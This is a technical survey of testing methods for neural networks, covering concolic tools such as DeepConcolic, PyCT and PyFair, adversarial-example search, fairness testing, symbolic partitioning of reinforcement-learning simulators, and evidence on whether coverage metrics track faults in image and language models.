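Testing one input per pattern can miss a decision, because inputs with the same pattern can get different decisions. With both neurons on, y = 1 − 2x₂, which changes sign at x₂ = 0.5. The network approves (0.9, 0.4), where y is 0.2, and refuses (0.9, 0.6), where y is −0.2. A tester can search for a particular decision by adding a condition on the output, such as y ≤ 0, to the pattern's inequalities. The solver then either finds an input that satisfies them all or proves that the pattern contains none.

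The number of patterns limits how much of a network a tester can cover this way. A network with n neurons has up to 2^n patterns, which for 300 neurons is more than 10^90. Some of these patterns cannot occur for any input. With two inputs, ten neurons in one layer give at most 56 patterns instead of 1,024, because ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 regions. But this restriction rules out a much smaller share of the patterns for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

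Rounding is a smaller problem. Solvers usually treat the inputs as exact numbers, while the network runs in floating point. If the solver raises x₁ to 0.400000000001 and lowers x₂ to 0.399999999999, both become the same number in 32-bit arithmetic and h₁ stays off. The tester should require a small margin in the constraints and run the network on every input the solver proposes.

### DeepConcolic

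Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, present what they describe as the first concolic testing method for neural networks. Their tool, DeepConcolic, takes a trained network, at least one starting input and a list of test objectives. An objective might be that some test switches on neuron 17 of layer 3. The tool then works as follows:

1. It removes every objective that the existing tests already meet.
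2. It runs the existing tests and picks the test and objective that are closest to each other. For a neuron that no test has switched on, the closest test is the one that brings the neuron's input nearest to zero.
3. It looks for a new input, near the chosen test, that meets the objective. It does this by linear programming or by a more general optimisation method.
4. It checks that the new input lies within a set distance of an input whose correct label is known. If so, the input joins the test suite. If not, the tool tries again until it has used up its budget for that objective.
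5. At the end, it compares the network's label for each test with its label for the nearest known input. If they differ, the test is an adversarial example, meaning a slightly altered input that changes the network's answer.

The ranking in step 2 has to allow for differences in scale between layers. Suppose typical values go down to −10 in one layer and to −100 in the next. Relative to these ranges, a neuron at −2 in the second layer is closer to switching on than a neuron at −1 in the first. DeepConcolic therefore multiplies the values in each layer by a constant that brings them to a similar scale.

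For the linear programme in step 3, the tool keeps every neuron in the earlier layers on or off as before, reverses the target neuron's state and ignores everything after it. This keeps the problem linear, but it can miss solutions. Suppose the two-neuron network had a third neuron in its next layer, h₃ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.1). Starting from (0.2, 0.6), the tool would keep h₂ off, so the input to h₃ would stay at −0.1 and the solver would find no solution. But the input (0.6, 0.8) gives h₂ a value of 0.4 and switches h₃ on. The tool could find such an input only after another test had switched h₂ on.

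Linear programming also restricts how the tool measures distance. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), it works with only one of the tool's distance measures, the largest change to any single input. Straight-line distance involves squares, which would make the problem nonlinear, and counting the changed pixels requires the slower optimisation method. Berthier and colleagues also add filters to remove inputs that are close to real data but make no sense, such as a sensor record in which the smallest reading exceeds the largest.

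### Coverage targets from aviation software

The simplest list of objectives is neuron coverage, which here requires each neuron's activation to be above zero in at least one test. A more demanding list adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which safety standards for aircraft and car software recommend. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a car brakes when it is moving and there is an obstacle, one pair of tests must keep the obstacle, differ only in whether the car is moving, and produce different braking decisions.

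In the network version, a neuron is a decision and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. For each neuron i in one layer and each neuron j in the next, sign-sign coverage requires two inputs such that:

- i is on for one input and off for the other
- j is on for one input and off for the other
- every other neuron in i's layer is in the same state for both inputs

Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 such pairs, compared with 200 objectives for neuron coverage.

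The adapted rule is less able to isolate a cause than the original. In ordinary software, a condition is either true or false, so keeping the other conditions the same leaves only one possible cause. But a neuron's value can rise from 0.1 to 10 while the neuron stays on. In the two-neuron network, the output changes sign between (0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.6) although neither neuron changes state. A pair of inputs can therefore satisfy the rule for i and j even if changes in the other neurons' values caused j to switch.

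### What DeepConcolic found

Sun and colleagues tested networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They do not give the networks' numbers of layers or neurons. For neuron coverage, they compared the tool with DeepXplore, which follows gradients, starting each from one random image:

| Images | DeepConcolic, limiting the change to each pixel | DeepConcolic, limiting the number of changed pixels | DeepXplore, range over its three modes |
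|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.6% | 95.9% | 80.8–82.7% |
| Photographs | 85.0% | 98.6% | 77.6–83.3% |

DeepXplore finished in seconds, whereas DeepConcolic had a limit of 12 hours. The comparison does not show what DeepXplore would achieve with more starting images and the same time limit.

The share of tests that were adversarial depended heavily on the objectives and the distance measure. Neuron boundary coverage, the third row below, requires each neuron to go above an upper bound and below a lower bound.

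| Objectives | Digits, change per pixel | Photographs, change per pixel | Digits, pixels changed | Photographs, pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | Not run | Not run |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

On digits, the share of adversarial examples from neuron coverage was 26 times as high with one distance measure as with the other. As with the loan and reoffending models, the number of failures depends as much on how the tester made the inputs as on the model. The rows are also not directly comparable, because for the last two, Sun and colleagues started from 1,000 images and tested only some of the neurons. They left out sign-sign coverage with distance measured by the number of changed pixels because the optimisation took too long.

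Some of the adversarial examples differed from the original input by the smallest possible change, a single brightness level (1/255 of the full range) or a single pixel. But the limits allowed changes of up to 30% of the brightness range or 100 pixels. Near these limits, the oracle's assumption that the correct label stays the same is harder to defend.

DeepConcolic can also search for two nearby inputs whose outputs are unusually far apart. The largest ratio of output change to input change is called the Lipschitz constant, and a high value means that small disturbances can have large effects. For one digit, a million random pairs had ratios of at most 3.23, while DeepConcolic found a pair with a ratio of 10.38. DeepConcolic finds these pairs by numerical optimisation that only runs the network, so this result supports guided search more than constraint solving.

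### When the network is one part of a system

An adversarial example for a network does not necessarily make the surrounding system fail. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applied DeepConcolic to a system that follows vehicles in aerial video. The images cover about 35 square kilometres, and each vehicle is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. Two neural networks detect the vehicles. A Kalman filter then predicts each vehicle's next position from its last position and speed, and corrects the prediction with the nearest detection.

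The researchers sampled tracks of up to 30 frames. DeepConcolic altered the images in one to four successive frames so that the networks missed the vehicle. Some tracks then went badly wrong, but in others the filter continued from its own prediction and the track returned to the right vehicle. Making the networks miss the vehicle in more frames did not always increase the system's error. On one track, altering frames 9 and 10 caused a larger error than altering frames 9, 10 and 11.

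The paper shows example tracks but gives no failure rates, so it does not establish how often the filter compensates for the networks' errors. It does show why a tester cannot count every network failure as a system failure. The CARLA experiments include a similar case, in which a self-driving policy corrects one wrong steering command.

### Fairness tests with a Python concolic tester

DeepConcolic builds its inequalities directly from the weights, whereas PyCT, a concolic tester for Python, runs the network's code. PyCT replaces an input number with an object that holds both the number and a formula. Arithmetic updates both, so if the inputs are x = 0 and y = 5, a neuron that computes x − y produces the pair (−5, x − y). Every `if` adds a condition to the path. PyCT cannot track formulas through compiled array libraries, so the network has to run as plain Python loops.

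In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) used PyCT to look for people for whom a network's decision changes when only a protected attribute changes. They tested 25 small, fully connected networks, with race as the protected attribute in 12, age in eight and sex in five. For each person in the data, PyCT kept everything except that attribute fixed and used the solver to search for a value that would follow a new execution path.

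PyCT found an unfair pair in 23 networks, and Fairify did so in 19. Fairify splits the question into smaller ones and prunes the network before calling a solver. The comparison favours PyCT somewhat, because Fairify had a limit of 30 minutes per network, while PyCT ran 30 processes in parallel, in one case for almost 17 hours. PyCT took 40 and 45 minutes on two of the five networks where only it succeeded.

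The solver was most useful where unfair decisions were rare. Random sampling had estimated the share of unfair decisions at 0% on four of the networks, but PyCT found an unfair pair in each. One of these networks took 33 seconds and 13 people as starting inputs, while another took ten hours.

On one credit network, only Fairify found an unfair pair. PyCT started from 1,500 people, and none of its 15,000 solver queries had a solution. PyCT varies only the protected attribute, so it can find an unfair pair only if it starts from one of the two people in that pair.

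Huang and colleagues built PyFair to remove this restriction. It joins two copies of the network into a larger one with three groups of inputs: the protected attributes p of one person, the protected attributes p′ of another, and the remaining features n, which both share. The larger network outputs 1 if the copies disagree. The solver can choose all the features, and a 2-safety property of the original network becomes a property of a single run of the larger one.

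Suppose that x₁ is the protected attribute in the two-neuron network. The doubled network has inputs x₁, x₂ and x₁′ and four neurons. The solution x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.4, x₁′ = 0.9 is an unfair pair, because the network refuses (0.2, 0.4) and approves (0.9, 0.4). Doubling the network raises the number of possible patterns from four to as many as 16.

PyFair found unfair pairs in 15 of 17 doubled networks, taking from 10 seconds to more than 11 hours. The longest run was on a credit network that had taken PyCT 34 seconds, though PyCT had varied only sex, while PyFair could also vary age. PyFair also found nothing in about half an hour on the network where PyCT had failed and Fairify had succeeded, so it presumably missed an unfair pair there.

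Huang and colleagues also tested three networks that earlier researchers had retrained to make them fairer. Retraining had reduced the sampled share of unfair decisions from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%. PyFair found an unfair pair in each retrained network, so none was completely fair, but this took between four and seven hours. If 1% of random people receive an unfair decision, testing 299 of them gives a 95% chance of finding one, and the 598 runs this requires take very little time on a small network. The sampled rates also show that retraining helped, which a single counterexample cannot show.

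In principle, PyFair can also prove that a network is fair by exploring every path. Huang and colleagues tested this on five networks in which they had set all the weights leading from the age input to zero, so it was clear from the weights that age had no effect. PyFair proved this for two of the networks, in 40 and 1,798 seconds, and reached the 1,800-second limit on the other three. Even a completed proof applies only to the solver's model of the network, which uses exact arithmetic and whatever limits the tester set on the features.

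### Transformers and larger image networks

Transformers, the design behind language models, use attention, which weighs parts of the input against each other with softmax. Softmax contains exponentials, which PyCT cannot pass to its solver. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the inputs to each exponential as constants taken from the latest run. Softmax also subtracts the largest number in each row to avoid overflow, and most of the remaining branches come from the loop that finds this number.

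In the toy example, a symbolic input v has the value 2 in the first run. One comparison in the loop gives the condition 12 > 6v + 6, which is false for v = 2. The solver returns v = −3, which makes the condition true and leads to a different path. When the network runs on this input, its label changes from 9 to 8. The solver had no information about the label, because the condition came from the search for the largest number in a row and did not involve the network's output.

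Hong and colleagues tested five CIFAR-10 networks on the same 100 images, with 15 minutes per image. PyCT could change one of the 3,072 numbers that make up each image. The researchers compared PyCT with differential evolution, a search method that uses only the network's outputs, trying many candidates and keeping the best.

| Network | Parameters | Labels changed, PyCT | Labels changed, differential evolution | Mean time, PyCT |
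|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | 396,000 | 46 | 4 | 470 s |
| Transformer, two layers | 397,000 | 54 | 8 | 272 s |
| Transformer, eight blocks | 108,000 | 40 | 9 | 327 s |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 85 | 21 | 500 s |
| VGG16 | 15.0 million | 75 | 33 | 439 s |

VGG16, with 15 million parameters, is the largest network in any of these studies, but the solver had only one unknown, so the network's size overstates how well the method scales. An ordinary image file allows only 256 values for that unknown, and a tester could run the network on all of them. Setting it to random values changed the label in 1–5% of tests on the two-layer Transformer. The solver therefore did better than guessing, but this result doesn't show that it would do better than trying all 256 values.

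A changed label is also weaker evidence of a fault than a wrong label. Hong and colleagues did not exclude images that the network already misclassified, so some of the changes may have corrected an error.

The paper's other main idea is to choose the next branch by estimating how much the neurons involved influence the output. On the two-layer Transformer, compared with trying branches in the order found, a priority that combines this influence with a preference for short paths cut the median time from 468 to 230 seconds and raised the number of changed labels from 56 to 60. But nearly all of the gain comes from the preference for short paths. With that preference alone, PyCT also changed 60 labels, in a median of 239 seconds. With influence alone, it changed only 40, fewer than with no priority.

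### Compared with gradient attacks

The usual way to find adversarial examples is to compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input and take small steps in the most damaging direction. Each step takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network and can change every pixel at once. The method does not require rewriting the network in plain Python or encoding softmax for a solver.

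A solver can leave a flat region such as the one around (0.2, 0.6), find the smallest change within a pattern, and prove that a pattern contains no counterexample. None of the studies above shows that these advantages justify the extra computing time on realistic networks. Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with a gradient-based tool on coverage, not on adversarial examples found per hour. Hong and colleagues compared against a method that did not use gradients. Huang and colleagues tested networks that had been retrained with the help of gradient-based methods, but did not compare those methods with PyFair.

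The solver is easier to justify for a small control policy. A network that balances a pole has only four inputs, and a tester can ask the solver for two nearby states in which the network pushes in opposite directions, or for a state in which the pole leans right and the network pushes left. The solver may return a state that never occurs in practice, so the tester still has to check whether a run can reach it.

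### Symbolic execution of simulators

Because people write the code of simulators, the branches in that code correspond to rules of the simulated world. *Symbolic State Partitioning for Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, Varshosaz and colleagues, 2024) uses symbolic execution to help a learner instead of looking for bugs. Its method, SymPar, runs the environment's code on symbolic values and groups the possible states by the paths they follow. This produces the limited set of states that a table of Q-values needs.

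The braking car shows how such a grouping works. With a braking force of 5, a time step of 1 and an obstacle at position 10, one step could look like this:

```python
def step(position, velocity):
    if velocity <= 5:                  # stops during this step
        position += velocity**2 / 10
        velocity = 0
    else:                              # still moving afterwards
        position += velocity - 2.5
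        velocity -= 5
    if position >= 10:                 # hits the obstacle
        return position, velocity, -100
    return position, velocity, -5
```

Two `if` statements give four paths, and their path conditions divide the states into four parts. Writing p for the position and v for the velocity at the start of the step, they are:

- v ≤ 5 and p + v²/10 < 10: the car stops safely
- v ≤ 5 and p + v²/10 ≥ 10: it hits the obstacle while stopping
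- v > 5 and p + v < 12.5: it slows down and keeps moving
- v > 5 and p + v ≥ 12.5: it hits the obstacle at speed

The path conditions separate these cases exactly, but rounding both numbers down to multiples of 5, as in the earlier version of this problem, merges some of them. Two cars at position 5, one with a velocity of 6 and the other with a velocity of 9, both become (5, 5). Braking takes the first to 8.5 and the second into the obstacle, yet the table has only one Q-value for both.

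The number of parts depends on the code, not on the size of the world. For example, suppose an agent in an empty square room can move one cell in any of four directions and stays put if it hits a wall. Combining the path conditions for all four actions gives nine parts: the interior, four edges and four corners. The number is the same whether the room is 10 by 10 cells or 1,000 by 1,000.

States in the same part behave alike for one step, but they may need different actions to reach a distant goal. If the goal is in the middle of the room, nearly all the cells belong to the same part, so an agent that observes only which part it is in must choose the same action to the left of the goal as to the right. Running several steps symbolically would divide the room more finely, but it would also multiply the number of paths. Each of the four actions has two outcomes, so one step has up to eight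 paths, two steps have up to 64 and five have up to 32,768, although many of these are impossible.

Branches within one step multiply in the same way. The analysis must also intersect the parts for different actions, so three braking forces with four parts each give up to 64 combinations. A solver can discard empty combinations, but it has to check them first.

Loops cause problems only when the state affects how often they run or which branches they take. A loop that always adds up ten forces just makes the formula longer, but a loop that advances a falling ball in small steps until it lands has a different path for every possible number of steps. The tester has to limit the number of steps and give the states that need more a part of their own, or the learner will reach a state that is missing from its table. If ice sometimes carries the agent sideways at random, the tester can treat the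 random number as an additional input, so that each outcome gets its own path.

Path conditions can also help choose where training runs and tests begin. A solver can return one start state from each part of the state space that a path condition describes, including parts so narrow that random sampling would almost never enter them. It can also return states exactly on a boundary, because symbolic execution extracts the boundary from the code. The random generators in the mutation tests of reinforcement-learning environments almost never produced such states.

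### A policy and its simulator together

To test a whole reinforcement-learning system concolically, the solver would have to follow the policy network and then the simulator at every step. A policy with 20 neurons that acts for ten steps involves 200 sign tests, plus the simulator's branches. The arithmetic also gets harder. The braking car's path condition already contains a squared velocity, and after a second step the solver must handle a network applied to that square. PyFair ran out of time on much simpler questions about a single decision.

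The vehicle-tracking study joins a network to other components that act over time, but it analyses only the network symbolically and then runs the tracking software normally on the altered images. A similar approach would suit a policy. Symbolic execution of the simulator supplies unusual start states, the policy runs normally from each one, and the tester checks a property over the whole run. This cannot prove that no failing run exists, but the solver never has to handle ten steps at once.

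Some research uses reinforcement learning to decide which branch a concolic tester should try next. The program under test is then conventional software, so the results do not show whether a learned policy is safe. A literature survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, makes the same distinction. It covers 89 papers on testing deep-learning models and excludes papers that use such models to test traditional software.

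Language models may ease some of the solver's difficulties. In Luo and colleagues' agentic concolic execution, an agent also translates the code into constraints, so the tool, ConcoLLMic, does not need a hand-built model of each programming language or outside system. This could help with simulators, which often combine Python with compiled physics engines. Luo and colleagues evaluated ConcoLLMic on 12 real programs. *ConcoLixir* (2026) also adds a language model to concolic testing of Python programs.

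If an agent proposes an input that doesn't follow the intended path, the mistake does little harm because running the program once exposes it. Wrongly concluding that no input can follow a path is more serious, because no single run can check that conclusion. A tester who used such an agent to divide a simulator's states into parts could miss a whole part without noticing, along with every start state it would have supplied.

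## Whether coverage figures track faults

DeepConcolic uses a solver to reach coverage targets, and coverage-guided fuzzers keep any input that adds coverage. Both approaches are based on the assumption that tests which exercise more of a network find more of its faults. Researchers have checked this assumption repeatedly since 2019, and most of the results are evidence against it.

### What coverage shows in conventional software

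Low code coverage is a useful warning because a developer can act on it. For example, if no test enters the branch of a pump controller that closes a valve at high pressure, the developer can read that branch, work out which requirement it serves and write the missing test.

Aviation uses coverage in this way. Under DO-178C, the main guideline for software in airliners, developers derive tests from the requirements and then measure which code those tests ran. If no test reached a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. For the most critical software the measure is MC/DC, the rule that Sun and colleagues adapted for networks.

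High coverage is much weaker evidence that a test suite is good than low coverage is that it is poor. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five Java programs and measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it detected. Large suites tend to do well on both because they contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and detection was low to moderate. Studies of neural networks face the same problem, because adding almost any input can raise coverage.

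### Criteria beyond neuron coverage

Neuron coverage asks only whether each neuron's activation exceeds a threshold on some test. Most later criteria start from the range of values that each neuron produced on the training data:

- *k-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- *Boundary coverage* counts how often the tests push a neuron above or below its training range, with two targets per neuron. *Strong activation coverage* counts only the upper targets.
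- *Top-k coverage* counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

A network with three neurons, A, B and C, shows how these differ. Suppose that each neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and that four tests produce these activations:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

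For 2-section coverage, the sections run from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. The first two tests reach the upper section for A and the lower one for B and C, which is three of the six. Coverage then grows as follows:

| Criterion | Tests 1–2 | Tests 1–3 | Tests 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| 2-section coverage | 3/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Top-1 coverage | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
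| Boundary coverage | 0/6 | 0/6 | 1/6 |

Test 3 adds two sections but no neurons. Test 4 adds a neuron but no sections, because 1.3 lies outside C's training range. These figures would be the same whether or not the network answered the four tests correctly.

Two other measures combine the activations of many neurons. *Surprise adequacy* measures how much a test's activations differ from those on the training data. One version estimates how likely the activations are, given the training set, and another measures their distance from the training activations. *NLC* (neural coverage), which Yuan, Pang and Wang introduced in 2023, adds up the variances and covariances of the neurons in each layer. It is high when the neurons' values vary widely and move together or in opposite directions.

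Unlike the other criteria, NLC can fall when a tester adds a test. If a neuron outputs 0 on one test and 1 on another, its variance is 0.25. A third test with the value 0.5 lowers it to about 0.17. A variant called NLC+ avoids this by ignoring inputs that would lower the total, but its result depends on the order of the tests.

A coverage figure can depend more on the criterion than on the tests. Usman, Sun and colleagues measured how much of several networks the standard test sets cover in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022). TinyTaxiNet, the third network below, estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway.

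| Criterion | LeNet-1, digits | ResNet20, photographs | TinyTaxiNet, runway images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% | 67.65% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.81% | 13.99% | 52.94% |
| 10-section coverage | 95.0% | 98.75% | 62.35% |
| 1,000-section coverage | 60.23% | 71.16% | 43.54% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.87% | 5.55% | 2.01% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 5.77% | 24.66% | 27.60% |

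A coverage figure means little without the criterion and settings used to compute it. It also has no fixed relation to accuracy. For example, ResNet20 misclassified 31% of a set of photographs that covered all its neurons.

Usman and colleagues report 88.57% top-k coverage for LeNet-1 with k = 10 but 1.0% with k = 1,000, which looks like a fault in the measuring tool. By their definition, raising k cannot lower coverage, because any neuron in the top 10 is also in the top 1,000. A property-based test of the tool could check this rule on random activations.

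### Coverage as a guide for finding faults

The first evidence for these criteria came from tools that use them to search for faults. DeepXplore starts from an input that several networks classify the same way. It then follows gradients to change the input so that one network disagrees with the others and an inactive neuron also switches on. Pei and colleagues included the second goal because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same fault in different forms.

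Across 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, DeepXplore took about a second on a laptop to find each input that caused a disagreement. Its inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs. Retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3% compared with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs. But DeepXplore searches for disagreement directly, so the number of faults it finds is not evidence that coverage helped find them.

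In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) considered neuron coverage too easy to satisfy. They cite a result that 25 random images activate nearly every neuron of a digit classifier, after which the measure can no longer guide a search. Their tool instead records each input's activations and counts an input as new coverage if its activations are farther than a distance L from those of every earlier input. A smaller L counts more inputs as new. They often got good results by recording only the last layer or the one before it.

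One TensorFuzz experiment used a digit classifier with a deliberately badly written loss function. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the data set made it produce a NaN. TensorFuzz altered images at random, kept those that added coverage, and quickly found inputs that did produce one. It succeeded with several sets of random starting weights. A NaN is an unambiguous failure, so the oracle was reliable. But the fault was in code that a person had written, so the experiment shows little about whether coverage helps to find wrong answers that a network has learned.

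The argument for NLC is that a network's behaviour depends on how its neurons act together, whereas neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage treat each neuron separately. NLC was tested partly by checking whether it scores a varied set of inputs higher than a repetitive one, and later researchers adopted this test.

### Coverage and robustness

Li, Ma and colleagues questioned the whole approach in a short 2019 paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They found adversarial examples throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide up. If that is right, a tool that looks for adversarial examples will find them almost anywhere, including in regions that earlier tests covered.

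Later the same year, Dong, Liu and colleagues examined the question on a much larger scale in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 25 networks to recognise digits or small photographs, attacked each one by three methods and retrained it separately on the results of each attack. For the resulting 100 networks in total, they calculated 25 measures of coverage, robustness and the effects of attack and retraining. They used over 6,100 hours of GPU time.

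One robustness measure, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an input that can change the network's answer. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, with Kendall coefficients between −0.16 and −0.29. A coefficient of −0.2 means that the network with higher coverage was less robust in 60% of pairs of networks, ignoring ties. The only positive correlation between a coverage criterion and robustness was a weak one, for strong activation coverage on photographs.

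Dong and colleagues used the same test images for all networks trained on the same data, so this part of the study compares networks rather than test suites. It shows that high coverage is no reason to trust one network more than another. Usman and colleagues nevertheless suggest favouring the model with higher coverage on most criteria when choosing between models for the same task.

In a second analysis, Dong and colleagues examined whether retraining a network on added tests that raise coverage makes it more robust. They found no correlation between the change in coverage and the change in robustness, except a negative one for top-k coverage on photographs. One explanation they suggest is that retraining can produce a rather different network, which is not guaranteed to be more robust.

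*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) summarises two 2020 studies that tested coverage as a guide for generating inputs, and replicates one of them. Harel-Canada and colleagues added raising neuron coverage as a second objective to PGD, an attack that repeatedly follows the network's gradient. This made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples. Yan and colleagues compared PGD with DeepHunter, a fuzzer that transforms images, for example by rotating or blurring them, and uses coverage to decide which to keep. PGD exposed more failures, and retraining on DeepHunter's images did not steadily improve the networks as coverage rose.

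Yang and colleagues repeated the second study with an additional data set, a larger network and another gradient-based attack. They again found that none of their quality measures improved steadily as coverage rose. This test is rather strict, since a measure that improved overall would still fail it by falling once.

Their most informative experiment varied only coverage. They transformed training images and selected those that the current network misclassified. One version retrained the network on selected images that added coverage, and the other on selected images that added none. If coverage identified the more valuable failures, the first version should have produced better networks. The differences on 11 quality measures had p-values from 0.079 to 0.487, all above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. This result gives testers no reason to prefer images that add coverage, although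 a larger experiment might detect a small difference.

Yang and colleagues also confirmed that gradient-based attacks cause more misclassifications than DeepHunter (p < 0.001). That comparison is less informative about coverage, because the attacks use the network's weights to choose each change, while DeepHunter transforms images at random. Comparing DeepHunter with equally random transformations that ignore coverage would isolate the effect of coverage.

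The two kinds of method also found different failures. Retraining on gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, which gradient attacks cannot do, but the problem remained when Yang and colleagues limited it to changing pixel values. A tester who needs protection against both kinds of input therefore has to use both kinds of method, even if one finds many more failures.

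### Language models

All these studies used image networks. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven criteria on six Transformer language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The paper includes two text-generation tasks, but its main results concern four classification tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and three kinds of model. Encoder-only models such as BERT process a whole text at once, decoder-only models such as Llama-2 predict one token after another, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two designs.

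The seven criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, NLC, NLC+ and causality-aware coverage, which measures how many of the network's connections show up as statistical dependencies in the test results. Some criteria had several settings, so there were 11 versions, or 33 configurations across the three kinds of model.

The first experiment separated the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They made one altered set in which the model's answer stayed the same and another in which it changed. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question did not change the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did. They then added each set to the original texts and measured the increase in coverage, which runs from 0 to 1. Each pair in the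 table gives the increase from harmless changes first, then the increase from changes that caused an error.

| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 / 0.041 | 0.024 / 0.026 | 0.028 / 0.030 |
| 100-section coverage | 0.038 / 0.042 | 0.028 / 0.029 | 0.042 / 0.044 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.216 / 0.221 | 0.193 / 0.198 | 0.208 / 0.199 |
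| NLC | −0.019 / −0.013 | −0.007 / −0.013 | −0.033 / −0.028 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.001 / 0.006 | 0.007 / 0.010 | 0.005 / 0.006 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that changes that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless changes. Elsewhere they give 0.28%, and the average over all 33 configurations in their table is about 0.23 percentage points. The difference is small by any of these figures. In the table, harmless changes raised coverage about 95% as much as changes that caused errors.

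The difference is probably real, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 configurations, but it is too small to be of much use. If boundary coverage rises by 0.2 after a tester adds new texts, the tester cannot tell from the rise whether the model got any of them wrong. Neuron coverage in decoder-only models is a partial exception, because errors raised it about twice as much as harmless changes did. Even there, the increase alone does not show whether it came from a few errors or many harmless inputs.

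The result applies to small changes to ordinary text. Ren and colleagues leave prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the input, to future work. Prompt injection may well change the activations more than a misspelling does, and so could jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

#### Diversity

Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two repetitive sets, each made up of a small sample of those texts and many slightly altered copies. One repetitive set was as large as the original and the other was larger. A criterion passed if its coverage was highest for the original set, next highest for the larger repetitive set and lowest for the smaller one. Criteria passed in 26 of the 33 configurations. With text generation included, the paper reports 44 of 56, though its tables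 contain only 55 configurations.

The comparison between the original texts and the larger, repetitive set is the most revealing because the original set is more varied but smaller. By the paper's figures, the original set had higher coverage in 30 of the 33 configurations. Two of the exceptions were ties, with neuron coverage already at or near 100%, and in the third the repetitive set was 0.002 higher on NLC+.

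A similar experiment tested whether coverage reflects the balance of categories. It compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category and 5,000 divided equally between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of the 33 configurations. Coverage is most useful for this when the texts have no labels, because a tester with labels can count the texts in each category.

#### Guiding the search

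In the last experiment, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer. It started from 1,000 texts and altered them, for example by replacing words with synonyms. If an altered text raised coverage, the fuzzer kept it to alter again. Each method generated 10,000 texts.

| Guidance | Texts that changed the model's answer | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
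| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

The paper's introduction gives the improvement as 3.35%, but no result in the paper matches that figure. The abstract's 4.56% is the percentage-point difference between 20.45% and 15.89%, and it applies to the three criteria together. In relative terms, the combined guidance found 29% more failures. Neuron coverage alone added only 0.15 percentage points.

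Guidance also takes time that a tester could spend on more random texts. At a success rate of 15.89%, about 12,870 random texts would produce 2,045 failures. To match the guided search, the fuzzer would have to generate and run the extra 2,870 texts in 265 seconds, or about 11 a second. A GPU can probably do this easily, at least for the smaller models. The paper does not report how long the unguided search took, so it is unclear which method finds more failures per hour.

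The comparison may also have favoured guidance because, as Ren and colleagues describe it, the unguided method altered the original texts, whereas the guided one could alter the same text several times. Repeated changes are more likely to produce a different answer, but also more likely to change the text's meaning so that the new answer is correct. A fairer baseline would keep a random selection of altered texts and alter them again. In the tests of MDPFuzz, a simpler fuzzer of this kind, without coverage guidance, found at least as many failures as the guided one.

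### Why the link is weak

Programmers don't assign a purpose to each neuron as they do to each line of code, so when a neuron never activates, a tester can't look up which requirement it implements. There may also be no realistic input that can activate it. If an input does activate the neuron, the tester can't infer the correct output from that and still needs a separate oracle.

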